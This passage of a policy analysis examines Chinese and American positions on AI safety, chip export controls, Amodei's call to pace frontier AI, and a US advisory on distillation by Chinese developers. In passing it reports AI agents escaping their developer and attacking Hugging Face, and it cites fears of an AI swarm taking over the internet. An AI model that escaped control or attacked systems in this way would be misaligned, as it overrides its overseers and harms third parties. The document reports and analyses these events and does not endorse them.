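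Some Chinese writers think this has already happened. Hu Dingkun (2026) gave two examples from June in *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real 'supervillain' of global AI?"), a commentary published on 8 July in *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry. The US Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models and temporarily barred all foreign organisations and citizens from using them. OpenAI had then released GPT-5.6 only to partners vetted by the American government. Hu wrote that Washington was invoking *anquan* to create a technology gap and give Americans first use of the best tools. His examples extend the complaint from chips to AI models.

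On 9 June the Chinese-language site of *Global Times* published *AI巨头喊“刹车”,小心被算计* ("AI giants shout 'brake': beware of being played"), a commentary by Chen Jing, a researcher at a Chinese society for technology and strategy. Chen (2026) compared a worldwide AI slowdown to limits on carbon emissions. In his account, rich countries industrialised first and then set a global ceiling on emissions in the name of the climate. They played down their own past emissions and made latecomers pay for the right to develop. He expects the leading AI companies, having gained from going first, to use public safety to press for limits on what models can do, thresholds on computing power for training, and standards for compliance reviews. These rules, he argues, will keep everyone else from advancing and force them to buy the leaders' products at high prices, making a temporary gap permanent.

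In his history, Chen leaves out that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission cuts only for industrialised countries, which did not include China. His argument is also weak against capability ceilings, because a ceiling at the current American level would favour China. It is stronger against a freeze at present levels, or against review standards based on the practices of American companies.

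Chinese writers can also find American texts that seem to support their view. In May Anthropic published a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules and standards, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). A writer who already believed that a technical lead and control over the rules go together could easily read that scenario as support.

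### Xi's formula of July 2026

Xi Jinping said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control" when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In the same speech, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, described Xi as reiterating his complaint about overstretching, and read the speech as a rebuke to the United States for its curbs on sharing technology.

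Xi can believe without contradiction that machines need limits and that no country should use those limits to hold other countries back. The first idea is about human control over machines, while the second is about how states treat each other. In Beijing's view, a government is overstretching security when it cites its own security to deny other countries technology they want for ordinary purposes.

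The formula is a rough test for proposals. A rule that every developer must be able to shut down its own systems would pass, while a rule that let only America's allies buy the best chips would fail. A mutual slowdown is harder to classify because it would restrain AI systems but also leave China behind the United States. Chinese officials could cite the first half of the formula to accept a slowdown or the second half to refuse it.

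The formula does not define how much security is too much. An American negotiator could easily make the same complaint about China, because its own doctrine of comprehensive national security is so broad.

The Foreign Ministry stressed other parts of the speech. Its spokesman Lin Jian summarised it for reporters that day (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). He listed openness, awareness of risk, respect for different civilisations and better global governance, but left out the phrase about overstretching. He spent longer on what China was offering other countries, such as 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. He also praised the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries had signed its founding agreement the day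 before. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said in June that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

So Beijing wants more countries to write the rules, not just the leading one, and to do so in organisations where China has a strong voice. Officials in Washington may well have the same suspicion about the Shanghai organisation that Chen has about an American-led one.

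### The replies to Amodei in September 2026

*Global Times* published its commentary on Amodei's essay on Sunday 13 September. Beijing Daily carried it that afternoon as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), which means "Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". The English version uses the phrase "Cold War playbook" instead.

Despite its dismissive title, the commentary accepted that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and called these a problem for all humanity, according to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展*. It objected to the order of Amodei's plan, which it described as widening the gap by cutting off China's technology and only then negotiating a joint slowdown. It concluded that his true aim was to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. As quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown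 Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, it also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" worldwide, which is a threat of sorts but also a request for China to be included.

The Foreign Ministry replied the next day in more general terms. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, quoted the spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global AI governance and serve no one's interest. The sentence does not mention Amodei, chips or containment. It does not rule out slowing down, although several foreign commentators thought it did, and a Chinese diplomat could have entered talks without contradicting it.

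The Commerce Ministry, which deals with the chip controls, was blunter. In remarks published by *Global Times*, it treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan pointed out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Trump had dismissed the call for a slowdown the day before.

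*China Daily* called Amodei's essay a "self-serving bid for profit" by an American technology elite, according to Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm Trivium China, on the Trivium China Podcast. Chen had made the same charge in June, noting that Anthropic had called for a global slowdown three days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published by Global Times on 14 September, quotes Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei. Liu said that once people believe a technology will decide national security, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market.

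Chinese commentators' charges of profit-seeking and containment fit together less well than they suggest. If Amodei wrote the essay to protect his company, it is poor evidence of what the American government wants. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, tried to reconcile the two charges in the same *Global Times* report by saying that some American officials share Amodei's wish to hold China back. The essay is stronger evidence of what Amodei himself wants, because in it he called for cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

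Hu Xijin, the former editor of *Global Times*, wrote a version for a popular audience in a commentary that appeared on a Chinese news site on the evening of 13 September. In Hu Xijin (2026), *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* ("The US tries its utmost to suffocate China, then chokes itself"), he described American AI as an ever larger brain on a feeble body, short of electricity, factories and practical uses. He wrote that China was developing the brain and the body together. He also listed alarming American statements, including a remark he attributed to a deputy director of the CIA that Chinese AI companies are legitimate targets for espionage.

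Hu took the danger of rogue AI seriously. He wrote that the technology was showing signs of betraying humans and that Amodei had no idea what to do about it. Chen, by contrast, had in June called fears for human survival absurd and dismissed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as speculation. The *Global Times* commentary described the danger as real and shared by every country. All three nonetheless complained of containment. Persuading Chinese readers that AI is dangerous may therefore do little to reduce their suspicion of American proposals. A Chinese writer who complains of containment may also be as worried as Amodei about losing control of AI.

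### Chinese voices for cooperation

Xiao has argued since May that talk of an "AI race" makes both countries less safe. If officials think of AI as a race, she wrote, they put speed first, find it politically awkward to share information, and begin to read the other side's precautions as strategic moves. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she was especially worried about accidents. A malfunctioning AI system can look like a weapon, and because such systems act quickly, officials may have little time to find out which it is.

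She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow steps, including technical exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint exercises that simulate system failures, discussions of terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. On 3 September she published another article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), whose title sums up her position. Ten days later she told *Global Times* that Amodei wanted more restrictions on Chinese companies in order to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage. She can hold this view of an American executive's motives and still want cooperation with the United States.

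Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. He wants China and the United States to agree on shared terms for AI risks and on a minimum framework that would survive their rivalry. In May CICIR published an essay arguing that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and other crises, and that only these two countries have the means to lead the world towards effective governance. Because CICIR answers to the ministry, it is very unlikely to have published the essay by mistake.

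Cai wants cooperation to be reciprocal. In her May essay she supported exchanges on incident reporting, model evaluation methods and deepfake detection. But she said China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States had defined on its own. She also wanted developing countries to have a part in global governance.

Diplomats have made similar statements. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, suggested a "race to the top" on safety. On 15 September, the day after Guo's rebuke, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two governments should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

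Nine days later, as Xi arrived in the United States, *China Daily* published *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua distinguished the two countries' competition over chips, models and export controls from the risks they share, including cyberattacks and AI agents that no one can control. He suggested that the two governments each name the departments responsible, agree on which incidents require notification, and hold regular meetings of officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo said that "as long as China and the US are talking, that's a good thing". *China Daily* had seen only greed in Amodei's proposal, but this article shows that it did not object to cooperation itself.

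Between them, these authors support exchanging views, warning of incidents and sharing testing methods, the first three of the four forms of cooperation. None asks for a limit on how capable Chinese models may become. Sun came closest in May by proposing that the two countries agree on "red lines" for AI in nuclear command systems, but these would limit only how AI is used.

### What published texts reveal

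Officials and state media in China publish within limits that the Party sets, so what they publish is good evidence of those limits. In September 2026 a Chinese author could call AI dangerous, accuse Americans of exploiting the danger, and ask for talks with them about it. The silence about restrictions on Chinese models is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody in these circles thinks such restrictions are wise, or perhaps some do but no editor would print that view.

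These writers also had different audiences in mind. Hu Xijin wrote in Chinese for readers who would enjoy hearing that American AI is a cripple. Xiao's essays on cooperation were in English, and *China Daily* publishes in English largely for foreigners. An American who read only the English pieces would think Beijing more relaxed than it is, and one who read only translations of Hu would think it less relaxed than it is.

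A Chinese government that feared containment would denounce Amodei's essay, but so would one that only wanted time to catch up. By the reasoning in the previous section, such a denunciation should hardly change an American official's opinion of what Chinese leaders privately believe.

Public complaints also don't show what Beijing will accept in negotiations. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials, unhappy about export controls and other American measures, first gave American requests for AI safety talks "the cold shoulder". They later agreed to put AI on the leaders' agenda, although the controls were still in place, because in his view they had gradually realised there was no major downside. In 2026 the change was faster, with the AI dialogue and the incident channel announced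 only eleven days after Guo's rebuke. Criticism in the press evidently doesn't stop Beijing from agreeing to forms of cooperation that require little of it. It is unknown whether Beijing would also agree to limits amid such criticism, since it has not accepted any on the development of its models.

### Outside readings of China's position

Schaefer thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. She said that the September replies look dismissive on the surface, but that people who read them that way miss how much AI regulation Beijing is already planning. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". If Schaefer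 and Su are right, Beijing might consider a slowdown that it helped design and that did not single out China.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would expect even that to fail for now. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese companies and policymakers believe rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off, partly because they have less computing power and see slower progress. They therefore have little reason to slow down, and want to move faster to close the gap. They worry more about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and unrest that could threaten the Party.

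Chan did see limited signs of change. He noted that Chinese officials had warned about security flaws in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and that after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the head of China's main security agency had warned of AI-led attacks on critical infrastructure. State media widely covered the July attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents, and a senior official at the cyberspace regulator then spoke of "extreme loss of control". If Chinese thinking depends on how near the danger seems, more such incidents could change it faster than rewording American proposals would.

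The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry, looks instead at which parts of the Chinese state have power. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) wrote that Americans argue about safety and speed, whereas the main Chinese debate is about control and speed. Her best evidence is the September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He began with political security and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could trigger unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing AI development.

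In Lee's account, speed mainly means how quickly people adopt AI. China's "AI+" plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Two economic agencies are central to carrying it out, and local officials have their own reasons to show results. Chinese researchers and officials who work on catastrophic risks seem to have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Lee also responded to Xi's call for human control by asking "whose control?", and an official in the security ministry might answer that it means the Party's.

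Schaefer's reading best explains the September texts, which mostly object to China being cast as the threat. It does not explain why even the Chinese experts who favour cooperation ask for so little restraint. Chan's account can explain this by what Chinese policymakers expect of the technology, and Lee's by what their ministries want from it. CICIR's essay is some evidence against Chan's account because it treats loss of control as a danger to several domains at once, but a think tank essay is weaker evidence of policy than an adoption target.

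A serious AI accident inside China would test these readings. Chan's account implies that it would make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. Schaefer thinks it could make Beijing reconsider open-weight releases, but based on the response to COVID-19, she would expect the authorities to restrict access before sharing what had happened.

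## Whether American controls and safety proposals are meant to slow China

Chip controls, Amodei's essay and American safety rules come from different sources, though Chinese commentators often treat them as parts of one policy. The Commerce Department writes the chip controls, Amodei wrote his essay as the head of a private company, and state legislatures have passed most of the binding American laws on AI safety. One of these could be an attempt to hold China back even if the others are not.

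### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. It had long tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. Rasser (2023), testifying to a congressional commission on China, called this change the most important part of the speech because it overturned the old premise of export controls.

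The Commerce Department gave a narrower reason for the rules it issued three weeks later, on 7 October. It wanted to stop China from acquiring chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

Limiting China's military and slowing its technology companies are closely related aims. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council (NSC) and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, discussed both in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He thinks Chinese technology companies can no longer refuse to help the country's security services, so any technology with military uses will reach the army. If he is right, keeping advanced chips from the army means keeping them from most large Chinese companies too. But Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic,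 also objected on commercial grounds to American hardware in Chinese data centres, because he did not want it to help Chinese companies compete with American ones.

The controls grew over the next two years. In October 2023 the Commerce Department added less capable chips and more kinds of manufacturing equipment, and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop goods from reaching China indirectly. In December 2024 it added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. The department said these organisations made advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, or had supported China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. By that wording, a company could be listed for making advanced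 chips even if it had no link to the military.

In January 2025, just before Biden left office, the department announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and Iran could not buy them at all. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps on purchases. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared this to the Allied rationing system of the First World War.

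The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule set a cap on AI chip exports to Poland, which the aim of containing China does not by itself explain. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said the administration was worried about chips being diverted to China but also wanted to keep leadership in AI computing at home. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

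That same month, however, the Commerce Department also targeted chips that China makes for itself. It said in a press release that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, but later softened this to a warning about risks. China's Commerce Ministry complained that Washington was interfering with how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). The American legal argument was that Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology. Even so, if Washington had only wanted to keep America's best chips from China's military, it would have had little reason to try to restrict the use of Huawei's.

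### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the same ChinaTalk discussion that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of American cloud providers. He added that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Meta had roughly that much capacity worldwide at the start of 2024.

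Renting was possible because the Commerce Department had advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, a service that involves no shipment of goods, software or technology. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale calls the new rule a significant exception to that advice.

Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. That amount, tiny by the standards of frontier developers, equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in place can also need authorisation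 if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries and only have to file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

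The Commerce Department said it aimed to stop certain foreign actors from using this computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But the rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, not on what it does with the chips. A data centre that serves a Chinese developer of medical AI faces the same licence requirement as one that serves an army supplier. Officials will decide on licences case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could approve the first and refuse the second.

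The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media platforms, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. These systems are a large business for Chinese companies, and a government trying to damage the whole Chinese internet industry would be unlikely to exempt them. The rule seems to target advanced AI in particular.

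Beijing replied the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Two days later, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Xi still called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times (2026).

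### Evidence against a single plan

The United States has loosened its controls as well as tightened them. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. A government that put slowing Chinese AI above every other goal would not have allowed these sales. They could still serve a milder kind of containment, because Chinese companies that can buy second-tier American chips have less reason to buy Huawei's chips and so help Huawei improve.

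Washington has also suspended controls in trade talks. A rule that took effect in September 2025 extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them. After negotiations with China, the Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year that November, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs warned that the possibility of trading controls away undermines the security case for them. Chinese officials might likewise doubt that a chip endangers American security if Washington allows its sale in return for a share of the revenue.

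Officials also disagreed about the November rule. The Commerce Department announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC, which WilmerHale took as a sign of a split between agencies. The week before, there had been another dispute, over Megaspeed, a company suspected of smuggling chips to China. Treasury Secretary Bessent said several agencies wanted to blacklist it, while Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why Commerce Secretary Lutnick had not acted on a classified warning about it in May. Trump defended Lutnick and said relations with China were good, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*.

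Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier that month. He had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The timing of the rule may therefore owe as much to his departure and pressure from Congress as to any strategy. Chen Hong of East China Normal University took a similar view, telling Global Times that although the rule was part of a containment policy, domestic politics and "departmental power struggles" were driving that policy.

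This record fits a government that wants to slow Chinese AI but also wants trade deals, revenue and good relations with Xi. Its departments seem to rank these aims differently. That may not reassure Beijing, since the Treasury both leads the AI dialogue and directed the new chip rule.

### What Amodei asks of China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if developers used them to make AI safer.

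Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, considering whether compliance could be checked. Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in this order. *Global Times* had described the plan as cutting China off first and negotiating afterwards.

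Anthropic's CEO wants China's cooperation and said that slowing AI worldwide would require it. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he wanted Washington to stop selling AI chips to China and to penalise the distillation of frontier models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backed restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Under these proposals, China would have to slow down along with everyone else while losing access to American technology.

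Amodei justified combining these demands by arguing that democracies need "breathing room". He wanted them to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", almost repeating Sullivan's phrase from four years earlier. If American developers are eight months ahead, they can spend up to eight months on extra safety work before Chinese developers catch up. If chip controls stretched the lead to 16 months, they could spend up to 16. Someone who cared only about safety could therefore want both a slowdown and tighter controls.

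Someone who wanted time to make AI safer could support controls that preserve the American lead, but so could someone who cared only about American dominance. The difference would show in whether the United States actually used up its lead. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the gap would shrink, and Chinese officials could see Washington giving up some of its advantage for safety. If both slowed equally, the gap would remain. Amodei presented this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". That may reassure American readers, but it gives Beijing a reason to refuse coordination.

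The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He said Washington should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal. The threat might work, but it would also make the deal look more like containment.

Amodei supported chip controls long before he called for a slowdown. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in early 2025, he defended them as vital after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. He had already asked for the controls openly, so he did not need the safety argument as a cover for them. But his early support also suggests that he would want them even if China agreed to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he restated his third step as coordination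 with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which apparently means that China would get no chips in return for restraint.

Amodei's critics attack different parts of his position. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thought that Amodei had asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. He also asked how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. By the logic of the security dilemma, it would probably speed up. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci allowed that the arguments for chip controls might be sound, but he objected to Amodei's emphasis because he thought it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

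Amodei may also have had the commercial motive that Chinese commentators alleged. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A slowdown can suit whoever is ahead, among companies as well as countries. But profit does not explain everything. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate that Anthropic had cut off companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, which means turning away paying customers. Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. He seems to have meant the offer in his essay sincerely while also wanting China to stay behind.

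### Whom American safety rules bind

American safety laws mostly burden American companies rather than Chinese ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if safety regulation were a cover for containment. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They have to report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no nationality test, but the developers that meet its thresholds are mostly American, partly because export controls leave Chinese companies short of computing power. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act.

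The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would also apply to American developers, including his own company. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would set speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement and provide for pacing frontier development as a whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposed a federal law that would broadly override state laws.

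The table shows who directly bears each measure.

| Measure | Who bears the burden | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Chinese AI companies, and the chip sellers and data centres that serve them | American-headquartered companies in the five added countries, apart from reporting |
| Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation | Chinese developers, and American chip sellers | American AI developers |
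| Amodei's proposals for evaluators and speed limits | American developers | Chinese developers, unless Beijing agrees to similar rules |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers, mostly American | Smaller developers, including most Chinese ones |

Hu Dingkun gives the best example for the view that American restrictions are meant to slow China: the temporary ban on foreigners using two Anthropic models. But the ban also shut out America's allies, and most Americans had to wait too when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to vetted partners first. Chen Jing fears that rich countries may later turn their own review standards into conditions for everyone else, and a domestic law could become the model for such a standard.

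The Trump administration has not tried to impose safety rules on the world. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to centralize control of AI. Trump dismissed Amodei's proposal within a day, saying he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. KPBS reported that he then called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

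Trump's opposition to safety limits is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI safety is Washington's tool for holding China back. He would have a reason to support the limits if he thought they would slow China more than America, but he opposes them because he expects them to slow America more. His reasons offer Beijing little comfort, though, because a president who thinks the winner takes everything has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and would rather race whether or not China does.

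### What documents can show about motive

The charge that the United States is trying to contain China is strongest on chips. American officials said publicly that they wanted the largest possible lead, then restricted the hardware China needs to close the gap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Biden's policy as containment, driven partly by the belief that the first country to build human-level AI would dominate the others permanently. To that extent, the Chinese complaint is correct, whether or not the policy is justified.

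Safety ideas also played a part in the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing AI turned into concern about China. It traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it needs. A Chinese official who fears that a safety idea could become a trade weapon can therefore cite a precedent.

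The accusation that safety talk is a disguise for slowing China fits the American record less well than the simpler accusation that the United States wants to stay ahead. Washington has been largely open about its motives, justifying the chip controls by national security and the American lead, not by the danger of losing control of AI. Anthropic was just as open in its policy paper of May 2026, urging the United States not "to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up".

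The official reasons for a rule are weak evidence of why officials wanted it. The Commerce Department gets its power over exports from a law concerned with national security and foreign policy, so its lawyers would cite those purposes even if the officials behind a rule cared mainly about market share. Those officials may also have had different motives. The Treasury, the NSC and the Commerce Department all contributed to the November rule, and an official worried about cyberattacks could have supported it alongside one worried about Nvidia's foreign competitors.

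The concessions a government offers, and what it wants in return, are good evidence of its motives. If Washington offered to relax a chip control in exchange for Chinese restraint that inspectors could check, its concern about safety would be more credible, because it would be accepting a smaller lead for the sake of safety. So far it has relaxed controls in return for trade concessions and a share of Nvidia's revenue, but apparently not for any promise about AI safety.

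## Why Washington distrusts Beijing on AI safety

Americans who distrust China on AI safety say that Chinese companies copy American models, that Beijing talks about safety without practising it, that it would hide a serious accident, and that it uses international bodies to gain influence. They also point to Chinese hacking and to China's record under earlier agreements. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from a Washington security think tank, goes further and argues that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. If that were all the Party saw in AI, it would drop any safety promise that got in its way. The evidence for the individual accusations varies a lot in quality.

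### The distillation advisory of 8 September 2026

Four days before Amodei published his essay, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It claims that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

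American developers restrict access to their models from China. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies got around this through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and spread their requests over many providers, using software that switched routes when a provider blocked one. They designed some requests to draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is among the most expensive abilities to develop. The agencies concluded that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' work.

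The advisory's only claim about the government's role is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". By convention, American intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. Awareness is also a weaker charge than direction, since a government can know what companies are doing and not intervene. The summary and the opening of the attribution section both state this judgement without giving a reason. The agencies may have secret evidence, but readers have to trust the judgement without seeing any.

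The charges against the companies are more specific. The advisory lists which American models each one used, roughly when, and for what purpose. For example, it says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) noted that earlier accusations were less detailed.

But outsiders cannot check such lists, and the one for DeepSeek contains a mistake. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 to train a later version of V3, but then the stated period is wrong. The accusation may still be true, but the mistake gives Beijing an easy reason to doubt the rest of it.

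There is other evidence of distillation. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed as early as 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reported that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese laboratories, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has since reported further campaigns by seven laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. But Anthropic is not a neutral witness, because its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* used the campaigns by the first three laboratories to defend export controls, arguing that Chinese progress built on distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are.

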